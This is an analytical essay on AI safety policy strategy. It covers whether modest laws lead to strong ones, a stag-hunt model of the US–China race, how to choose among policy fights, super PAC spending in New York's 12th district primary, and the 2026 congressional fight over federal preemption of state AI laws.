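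A small measure can even increase support for a large one when people consider the two together. Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* reports that researchers in France found more support for costly measures, such as a lower motorway speed limit, when they paired these with symbolic ones, such as making officials travel by train. People seemed more willing to accept a burden if the powerful would share it.

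The easiest precaution for AI campaigners is to be frank about how little a modest law does. A group can support an incident-reporting bill while explaining that the bill wouldn't stop a dangerous model. Politicians have less reason to be frank, because a governor who has just signed a bill wants voters to think it solved a problem.

Voluntary promises by companies may reduce pressure for strict regulation more than weak laws do. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on environmental rules with voters, activists and government officials. Modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

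Most of the leading American developers signed President Trump's accord in September 2026, so this condition is nearly met in the United States. The public doesn't seem to have relaxed much, since most Americans still want more regulation. But officials, who would have to write a law, may be easier to satisfy than voters.

The evidence gives no good reason to expect a modest AI law to lead to a strong one by itself. It gives somewhat better reason to think the details matter. A law that provides for inspectors or auditors and leaves states free to go further looks more likely to lead to a strong one than a law that only requires companies to publish a document.

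### The race as a stag hunt

Someone can favor aiming directly at strong rules and still think modest rules are useful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes the case for strong rules in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that if competition leaves developers too little time to make each generation of AI safe, they can get that time only by slowing down. Anyone who thinks this could really happen but rejects restraint, in his view, is in effect planning to die if it does.

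People often reply that restraint is hopeless because an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither betrayed the other. On this view, the United States and China would each race whether or not the other did.

Carlsmith shows that this needn't be so. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, and 60% if a rival does. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. To complete the example with invented values, let a future led by your country be worth 1, one led by the rival 0.5, a shared future 0.75 and extinction 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

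| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | Average of 0.5 and 0.2 = 0.35 |

If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too, because 0.35 is better than 0.2. But if the rival holds back, you do better by also holding back, because winning the race isn't worth an extra 40 percentage points of extinction risk. If the rival sees its own position the same way, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both rush and one in which neither does.

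Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag but will settle for the hare if the other seems likely to leave. The obstacle is a lack of trust, which is easier to deal with than a constant incentive to cheat.

The table also shows how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own better choice. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, the condition is 0.675q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.35(1 − q), which is true when q is above about 0.46. A government that put the chance at 30% would rush, but it would hold back if inspections raised its estimate to 60%. Modest measures such as notices of large training runs could help build this confidence, provided that the rival could check them.

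Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in such a game. If each government announces that the other will obviously cheat, both may cheat even if neither wanted to.

### When it is not a stag hunt

The happier result depends on what each side values and believes. If one government thought a future led by its rival would be less than about a ninth as good as one led by itself, it would do better to rush even if the rival held back. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone wouldn't stop it, so the two governments would need an agreement with penalties.

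Beliefs about the danger matter even more. With the values in the table, a leader who put the risk from rushing below 25% would rush whatever the rival did, even if restraint removed the risk completely. Such a leader might not want an agreement. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That may be true, but leaders who consider extinction very unlikely won't think their country is building such an AI.

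The game can also become easier. If two rushed projects were more dangerous than one, because either could fail in its own way, the risk when both rushed might be far above 60%. Above about 73%, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival rushed. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this is the real situation, but he wants people to stop assuming that the worst version of the game is the right one.

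His argument is convincing for two players who each choose once, but the real race has more players, and some choose more than once. Companies race inside each country, governments change, and a country can hold back in public while a secret project continues. The example also assumes that people use the extra time well enough to bring the risk down to 10%.

### What restraint would cost

Delay has a downside even when everyone complies. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. It might also protect civilisation from other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Carlsmith puts the risk of such disasters at about 0.1% a year. He concludes that another year of delay is justified if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today.

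That is easy to achieve at first. If a ten-year pause reduced the risk from 50% to 10%, the risk would fall by an average of four percentage points a year. It would probably fall more slowly in later years, because researchers would solve the easier problems first. Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who would keep a ban until somebody could prove that AI was safe.

Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. Within a country, a regulator can decide which AI projects go ahead without running any of them, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from each other. Carlsmith favours making it illegal for a project to proceed until a neutral body has certified that it meets clear safety standards. The law requires far less of AI companies today.

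There is no such neutral body between countries. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its methods to inspectors, some of whom could work for China. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose restraint on everyone else. Either way, a few people would control the most powerful technology. Looking for secret research would also take surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself.

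Another risk is that democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian governments. A country could regulate its own companies while a rival didn't, or a pause could give the rival time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety dismiss this too easily. A permanent dictatorship with a superintelligence would also be a catastrophe, and preventing one danger may sometimes increase the other.

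These problems get worse the longer restraint lasts. If training efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. He also thinks the first few years of restraint would be the most valuable.

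Carlsmith wants serious work on restraint but rejects the view that the safety movement should give up technical research and campaign only for a ban. The essay is hardly a defence of his employer's interests, although critics may suspect that his position suits Anthropic, which sells AI and does that research. Mandatory certification would burden the company more than any current AI law.

### Whether a ban can be defined

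Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks no one could even draft a ban on superintelligence. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, his reply to Miotti, he argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than weight. He says no test can distinguish a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't. He concludes that the only effective ban would stop all advanced AI research and withdraw today's best models.

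Treaty drafters have mostly avoided this problem by banning something measurable. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposed prohibiting training above an agreed amount of computing. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors wouldn't have to test for that capability, because any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits would be presumed to be aimed at superintelligence.

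Many laws don't require proof that a particular act would have caused harm. A police officer doesn't have to show that a driver doing 150 kilometres an hour would have hit someone, because the law sets a speed limit. The limit will catch some harmless drivers and miss some dangerous ones, and a training compute threshold would likewise stop some useful models.

Kaplan also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban by looking for large data centres, since a data centre might be streaming films or processing orders. Satellite pictures alone wouldn't show what a data centre is for, but inspectors could check which chips it holds. It is much harder to tell what people are using AI chips for, and Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. This is the stronger part of Kaplan's objection,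 and it is a reason to expect that a ban would also stop a good deal of harmless work.

Kaplan supports some strong rules. He wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. A regulator that can approve a system can also refuse to, which would give it more power than any American AI law gives one now. It would also have to decide which systems count as powerful, so Kaplan's proposal needs the kind of line he says nobody can draw.

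### Whether anyone would enact one

An enforceable ban may still be politically out of reach, as the treaty's drafters admit. Carlsmith replies that people judge what is possible by today's politics, while AI may soon change daily life enough to change politics too. He adds that a campaign unlikely to succeed can still be worthwhile if extra effort raises its chances enough. But this is true of any unlikely goal, and he doesn't estimate how much campaigning for a treaty would raise the chances of getting one.

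Some countries might refuse to join a global ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes this and calls for monitoring and strict enforcement against them. Carlsmith points out that enforcement could eventually mean cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres, and that a war between great powers might endanger humanity's future. Domestic licensing carries much less of this risk, so the case for strong rules doesn't depend on a global ban.

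Campaigners can partly avoid choosing between a strong proposal and a modest one by putting both kinds of measures in the same proposal. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty combined a cap on computing with whistleblower protections and new channels of communication between governments. If negotiators rejected the cap, they could still adopt the rest.

Similarly, in both California and New York, a modest law followed a failed attempt at a strong one. The door-in-the-face effect probably doesn't explain California's law, because a year passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. A simpler explanation is that the first fight produced experienced campaigners, a worked-out text and a governor who had promised to do something.

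So far, the Illinois audit requirement is the only clear step from modest rules to stricter ones. Legislators may weaken even a modest bill before passing it, as California's did with SB 53.

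## How to choose among policy fights

Even someone convinced that modest rules can lead to strong ones has to decide which rule to work on. A foundation with money for one more project might have to choose among an audit bill, tighter chip export controls and a treaty. These differ in cost, who opposes them and how long a victory would last. Six criteria cover most of what matters in choosing among them.

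### Six criteria

The size of the effect is how much better things would go with the rule than without it. Campaigners tend to overstate this by comparing their bill with having no rules at all. For example, most of the leading American developers have already promised President Trump that they will hire independent auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. A federal law requiring frontier developers to hire independent auditors would add only what those arrangements lack, such as an auditor who answers to the government rather than to the company's board.

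A campaign's chance of winning matters less than the chance that one's own effort decides the result. If a grant raises a bill's chance of passing from 89% to 90%, it has added only one percentage point, even though the bill will probably pass. After the California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, the decision was Governor Newsom's, so another thousand letters to legislators would not have affected the outcome, but an adviser he trusted might have.

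Durability is how long a win lasts. President Biden's reporting order lasted about fifteen months. A statute is harder to repeal than an executive order, but it can become useless while still in force, as one based on a training compute threshold might.

Winning a policy fight can also open or close later options. A register of who owns AI chips would help a future government enforce a licensing system, a treaty or ordinary export law, so it is useful even to people who don't yet know which of these they want. A federal law that overrode state AI laws without replacing them would leave fewer options. The evidence that small laws lead to large ones is mixed, so judging a law by the options it would leave is safer than assuming that larger laws will follow.

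A bill's opponents can keep fighting the legislator behind it even after they accept a compromise. New York's RAISE Act angered the backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). According to Newsday, the group opposed the original bill and accepted the weaker version that became law, but made clear that it had not forgiven Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind the bill. It spent millions trying to keep him out of Congress.

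The remaining criterion is what else the same money and people could accomplish. Money is easier to count, but experienced people are often scarcer. A lawyer who spends six months improving a bill on chatbot advertising may not be free when a chip-tracking bill reaches a committee. Almost any fight looks worthwhile compared with doing nothing, so a foundation should weigh each one against its best alternative.

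### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, often choose between problems by asking how important, tractable and neglected each one is. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours turned this into a formula:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

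The three terms are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, and each 1% increase in spending solves 0.1% of it. If the world already spends $10 million a year, another $1 million is a 10% increase, which solves 1% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If the world already spends $100 million, the same $1 million does only 1 unit.

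The formula suits malaria nets because each net protects the family under it whether or not anyone buys another, and no opponent hires lobbyists when a new donor appears.

AI companies spend money to oppose regulation, but neglectedness counts only the money on one's own side. A crude way to include opponents is to assume that a campaign's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. If each side spends $1 million, an extra $1 million raises the chance from 50% to 67%. If each spends $10 million, the same amount raises it to only 52%. Extra money therefore helps much more in a fight where little has been spent, but only until the opponents notice. If they match the extra million, the chance returns to 50% and both sides have spent more.

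Opponents of a policy fight harder when they could lose more from it. A company that expects a licensing law to cost it $1 billion can sensibly spend $50 million to stop the law. Hardly anyone would lose that much from a law protecting whistleblowers.

Political gains also tend to be all or nothing. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the US Senate. Suppose a bill has 40, and each further vote takes $1 million of campaigning. The bill passes only if campaigners spend the full $20 million, so spending $19 million would produce no law. A bill with 59 votes and many donors may therefore be a better use of $1 million than a neglected bill with 40, though the formula would favour the neglected one.

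Nobody knows the exact count, so each million spent has some chance of deciding the outcome. A bill that nearly becomes law can also help the next attempt, as SB 1047 seems to have helped SB 53. Still, the formula is more useful for choosing which problem to focus on than for choosing which bill to fund.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores's campaign for Congress shows how quickly opponents respond. In October 2025, he entered the race for New York's 12th district, which covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who represents it. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that he was far from the lead when Leading the Future made him its first target, and that the attack boosted his campaign.

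Leading the Future's main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its opponents had created a rival network, Public First, with some money from Anthropic, and that network began spending on Bores's behalf. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, then promised about $3.5 million more. He told Newsday that the threats against candidates like Bores had prompted him to get involved.

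Successive counts show the spending escalating. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported the first round in February, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* has figures from later in the race, and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) gave totals three days after the vote.

| Count | Spent for Bores | Spent against Bores |
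|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government, February | $0.45 million | $1.1 million |
| Transformer, mid-race | $5.5 million | $4.2 million |
| Newsday, before the vote | Over $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge | $7.6 million |
| Rogelberg, after the vote | $19 million | $8 million |

Other news organisations' totals differ, probably because they included different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two rival networks alone. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report, put spending by all AI and technology groups at more than $29 million. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put spending against Bores at about $8 million. Even the smallest total would leave about $13 million on Bores's side, so the groups opposing him were outspent.

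Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who led by 40,106 votes to 35,822 (39% to 35%) on election night in June, according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). By Rogelberg's figures, Bores's supporters had spent about $530 for each vote he received.

It is hard to say what either side's money achieved. Lasher had been the favourite from the start and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, so Leading the Future can't take much credit for the result. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that the backlash against the attacks had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of a seat. But the attacks also brought in $19 million of support, and nobody can separate the effects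 of the backlash and the money.

The clearest problem with the $19 million is that a Bores win would have changed little, since Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Before the vote, Brad Carson, who runs Public First, told Newsday, "We win either way." That was a good reason to spend less. Anthropic's lobbying cost $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to WYSU. At that rate, $19 million would have paid for about three years of it.

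The best defence of the spending is that other politicians were watching. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal. If Leading the Future had defeated Bores without resistance, legislators elsewhere might have been more reluctant to sponsor an AI bill.

Leading the Future's model for this was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that frightened many members of Congress in 2024. But in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht had doubted that the method would work for AI. Few politicians cared about cryptocurrency, so they gave up little by yielding to Fairshake. Voters care more about AI, and a candidate can boast of being the industry's target. Leicht also expected heavy spending to attract money from the other side, which happened in New York.

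Fairshake now looks weaker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that in 2026 it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called in November. More than two-thirds of the money was cryptocurrency money, so this is weaker evidence about AI. But *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost.

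Losses like these fit earlier research. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. They found more effect in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. That suggests New York was a sensible place to try, though $19 million wasn't enough to win there.

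The AI networks seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. It is less clear whether the fight scared off politicians. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that congressional leaders have encouraged members to take no position on AI. But Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won his state senate race.

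### Four strategies

People who want AI regulated disagree about how to spend the next $19 million. One group wants to keep the agenda narrow. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes an imaginary astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth, warns the public on television and then posts constantly about zoning reform. People would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. The essay accepts that AI safety has to engage in politics about licensing and treaties, but it objects to "hobby politics", such as safety advocates' opinions on immigration or the Middle East, because each opinion reduces the credibility that the whole movement shares.

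The essay cites climate change as a warning. Oil companies spent decades presenting it as a left-wing cause, and activists made that easier by taking positions on unrelated issues. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations be formally nonpartisan and cultivate champions in both parties.

Discipline would probably help, but less than the essay suggests. According to the essay, climate policy also divided people because the remedies threatened an industry and resembled policies the left already wanted. AI regulation has both features, regardless of what its supporters say about zoning. One critic replied in the comments that safety advocates had lost more by avoiding the left, which already wanted to restrict AI.

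Dropping unrelated causes is also different from asking for fewer AI measures. A group that asks legislators for one thing is easy to remember, but it has fewer allies, because unions and child-safety groups, which bring voters, want something in return.

Another strategy is to pursue policies that few voters notice. Leicht describes how the "tech right", the technology investors and officials around President Trump, gained influence this way. They bring the president expertise and business connections but hardly any votes, so they do best on policies that matter little in elections. Safety advocates also have few voters of their own and could do the same, for instance by working on the budget of a government testing office or a definition in a defence bill.

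Leicht recommends a deal between safety advocates and the tech right. He argues that if voters' anger pushed tech-right officials out, populists with a poorer grasp of the technology would probably replace them. He also points out that the administration's AI Action Plan contains some useful safety measures.

But quiet politics usually favours business. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examined rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers generally got their way when voters weren't paying attention. An AI company can send ten lobbyists to a meeting that no journalist attends. Opportunities for quiet politics are also shrinking. Leicht warns that the tech right will lose influence as AI becomes a major issue, and safety advocates who rely on the same method would lose influence too.

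Other advocates would build political will first. They think AI safety already has plenty of ideas, since companies know of precautions they don't take and legislators have bills they don't pass. In their view, too few officials believe the danger is real. One meeting seldom changes anyone's mind, so advocates have to keep returning, and officials need to hear the same message from people who don't work together. Waiting for an accident wouldn't be enough, because an official who has never thought about losing control of AI might mistake the first warning for an ordinary software fault.

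This work keeps options open because it would help almost any later measure, but it is hard to show that one's own effort decided anything. It can also backfire if an official becomes convinced that superintelligence is close but hears no specific request, because they may conclude that the country should build it first.

AI still decides few elections, which is some reason to try now. Leicht distinguishes getting politicians to care about safety from getting them elected. Since elections are becoming more expensive to influence, he would first give politicians of every kind a reason to care.

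Leicht's main proposal is to make many separate bets. Employees of AI companies are becoming rich as their employers go public, and many want to spend money on AI policy, but only a few organisations could currently use it well. Leicht expects a single, visible safety network to provoke more opposition the more it spends, and he notes that opponents can stop it with much less money. The New York race is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because Lasher might have won without help from Leading the Future.

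Separate groups could also reach different politicians. A Republican worried about China may not want money from people with roots in the Democratic establishment, while a left-wing populist may not want any connection to AI companies. A bill that needs 60 senators probably needs support from both.

The chance of winning at least one campaign depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Ten independent campaigns that each have a 10% chance of success give a 65% chance of at least one win. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. Real campaigns would fall somewhere in between, because a scandal at one AI company could hurt every group that its employees fund. Splitting the money also works badly when a campaign needs a minimum amount to win. If passing one law takes $20 million, ten campaigns that get $2 million each may all fail.

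Leicht admits that this may strike people as undemocratic, but answers that the money is coming whether they like it or not. That is a fair reason for a donor to spread the money around, but it doesn't address the objection that a few thousand engineers shouldn't have so much influence.

The four strategies overlap more than their supporters suggest. One group can keep to a narrow agenda while its donors also fund many others. A foundation that can fund only one project can't diversify on its own, but it can choose a project that other donors have missed.

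### Five measures compared

Scoring forces people to say where they disagree. The scores below are invented for illustration and assume that each campaign gets the same budget. The effect if won is scored out of 100. The next column gives the percentage points the campaign would add to the chance of winning if nobody responded, and the one after that gives the share of those points left after opponents respond. Durability is the share of the effect that would last. A later options score above 1 means the measure opens more options than it closes.

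| Measure | Effect if won | Points added | Share left | Durability | Later options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | 3 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 32 |
| Independent audits | 8 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Chip export controls | 15 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 36 |
| Federal power to block releases | 30 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 23 |
| International ban | 100 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

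The total is the product of the scores, because adding them would put the ban far ahead even if it had no chance. Comparing totals also shows how much a foundation would give up by passing over audits. It would give up 4 points if it chose chip controls instead and 32 if it chose the ban.

Whistleblower protection has a small effect because someone still has to notice a danger and speak up, but few people would oppose it. Audits score well on later options because a licensing system would need experienced auditors. Chip controls score low on durability because a president can loosen them, but high on later options because chips are hard to recall once sold. The blocking power gets only two points because two governors and a president have declined to sign strong rules.

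A short window changes the ranking of policy fights. If the window closes in two years, durability and later options hardly matter, so the calculation replaces them with the chance that a measure would be working in time.

| Measure | Chance of working in time | Total, long window | Total, two-year window | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | 0.8 | 32 | 22 | 27 |
| Independent audits | 0.3 | 40 | 10 | 25 |
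| Chip export controls | 0.7 | 36 | 21 | 29 |
| Federal power to block releases | 0.6 | 23 | 14 | 19 |
| International ban | 0.05 | 8 | Under 1 | 4 |

Audits drop from first place to fourth, because auditors need time to hire staff and agree on standards. Whistleblower protection and chip controls are nearly tied for first. If the long and short windows are equally likely, chip controls have the best average, even though they don't come first in either. A foundation that doesn't know how much time is left may do best with a measure that is its second choice in both cases.

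The top three are so close that a small change in one score would reorder them. Other disagreements could be larger. Dean Ball, who fears laws aimed at the wrong danger, might give the blocking power 0.5 for later options, which would cut its long-window total from 23 to about 10. Someone who thought a campaign could add 1.1 points to the chance of an international ban, instead of 0.2, would rank the ban first in the long window. People could disagree about that political estimate while agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is.

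A frightening event could matter more than any of these adjustments. If such an event tripled the points a campaign could add for the blocking power, that measure's two-year total would rise from 14 to 43, almost double that of any other measure. Congress could act that quickly only if somebody had already written a workable bill. Writing one would cost a foundation far less than a congressional primary.

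## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Even after choosing a policy fight, campaigners may have to decide whether to accept a flawed bill or hold out for a better one. In June 2026, two members of Congress offered AI safety groups national rules for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year preemption of state AI laws. Several prominent groups refused. By late November, other members had proposed terms closer to what those groups wanted, but Congress had passed none of them.

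### From a moratorium to a bargain

Supporters of preemption first sought it without offering any safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general and seventeen Republican governors objected. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it could stay in the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

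Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it had clearly lost. The vote is better evidence that child-safety groups, state officials and populists in both parties could defeat preemption when its supporters offered nothing in return.

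Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money.

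The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. In it, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers.

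One reasonable argument for a single national rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could in effect decide how everyone's model is built. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing.

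The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are not much of a patchwork yet. A company that meets New York's deadline for incident reports, for example, has also met California's longer one. The patchwork argument for preemption is stronger as a prediction about what fifty legislatures might do later.

### The June offer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's SB 53 also caps penalties at $1 million, but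 per violation rather than per day.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the offer would also have required large developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits and hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the government, would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own plan, but a verifier could also conclude that the plan was too weak.

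The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would have run the system. The draft authorised $100 million a year for the office, up from $15 million, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the federal government, so a president who lost interest in AI safety could not have stopped enforcement alone.

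In return, states would have lost their laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, meaning Congress would adopt similar rules nationwide. But Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The draft would have ended some state rules without a binding replacement, such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI and their ordinary laws on product liability, privacy and civil rights.

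### Why safety groups refused

A few days before the draft appeared, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brad Carson, who runs both ARI and Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake". In his view, the draft would turn the minimum that states already required into the maximum they could ever require.

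The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks and loss of control. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, still opposed the preemption and said states had already done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection.

Trahan's office could answer that the draft left most of those laws alone, but the line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the law regulates development. Even if the state eventually won, the case might take up much of the three years.

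Leicht thinks the groups that refused the deal were betting that the terms would improve with time, because states were passing laws and voters were paying more attention to AI. They were also betting on staying in the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Most of its members, such as unions and child-safety groups, would never have given up state laws for rules on catastrophic risk alone. A safety group that took the deal might have had no allies in the next fight.

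Leicht thinks both bets were reasonable but had large downsides. He liked the draft but concedes it was probably never going to pass. His main concern is how it failed. One of ARI's advertisements ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. A legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the alliance on copyright or privacy could see how Trahan was treated and decide to stay out of AI policy.

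He also argues that an alliance built to stop bills is hard to turn into one that passes them. Its members agree about what they oppose, but to pass a federal law they would also have to agree on what states should give up and what they should get in return.

A group could also reject the draft's terms without attacking its sponsors. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "would be an excellent first step".

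### What changed in July

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six members introduced something close to that, the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would block states' own rules only on transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting, and only where those rules address catastrophic risks from frontier AI. California's rule on training data would probably survive, but the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

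The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that the model would contribute to a catastrophe. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court.

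A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 45 days could bring a fine of up to $450 million, which a company worth $2 trillion could afford. Wilful violations would also be crimes, and the prospect of prison may worry executives more than the fine.

The same section would also limit the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials with a concern like the one behind the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 would have to explain it in writing and defend it before a judge.

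*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay comparing the two texts, notes that the sponsors also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and added a public register of developers.

Other changes made the offer worse from the safety groups' point of view. The June draft would have given states their powers back after three years, but the July bill sets no end date for preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations and would displace state rules at once, even though a market in verification could take years to develop. Officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing verifiers, so for at least part of that time, state rules could be gone before the new ones worked.

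ARI also objected to how the bill defines an acceptable risk. A developer must reduce the danger until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a company expects a model to produce $100 billion of benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though few members of the public would agree to that bet. An independent verifier could dispute the company's figures but not the standard.

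The bill's audit requirement also has a gap that matters for superintelligence. It applies only to developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue, so a company that spent $5 billion building a model for its own use and sold nothing would not have to be audited. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation, but the bill's summary mentions no power to lower them.

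Federal oversight also depends on the office that carries it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill uses only a single line, among its definitions, to create the official who would write the rules, license verifiers and receive incident reports. If the office is badly staffed, the country could end up with weaker oversight than the states provided, whatever the bill requires.

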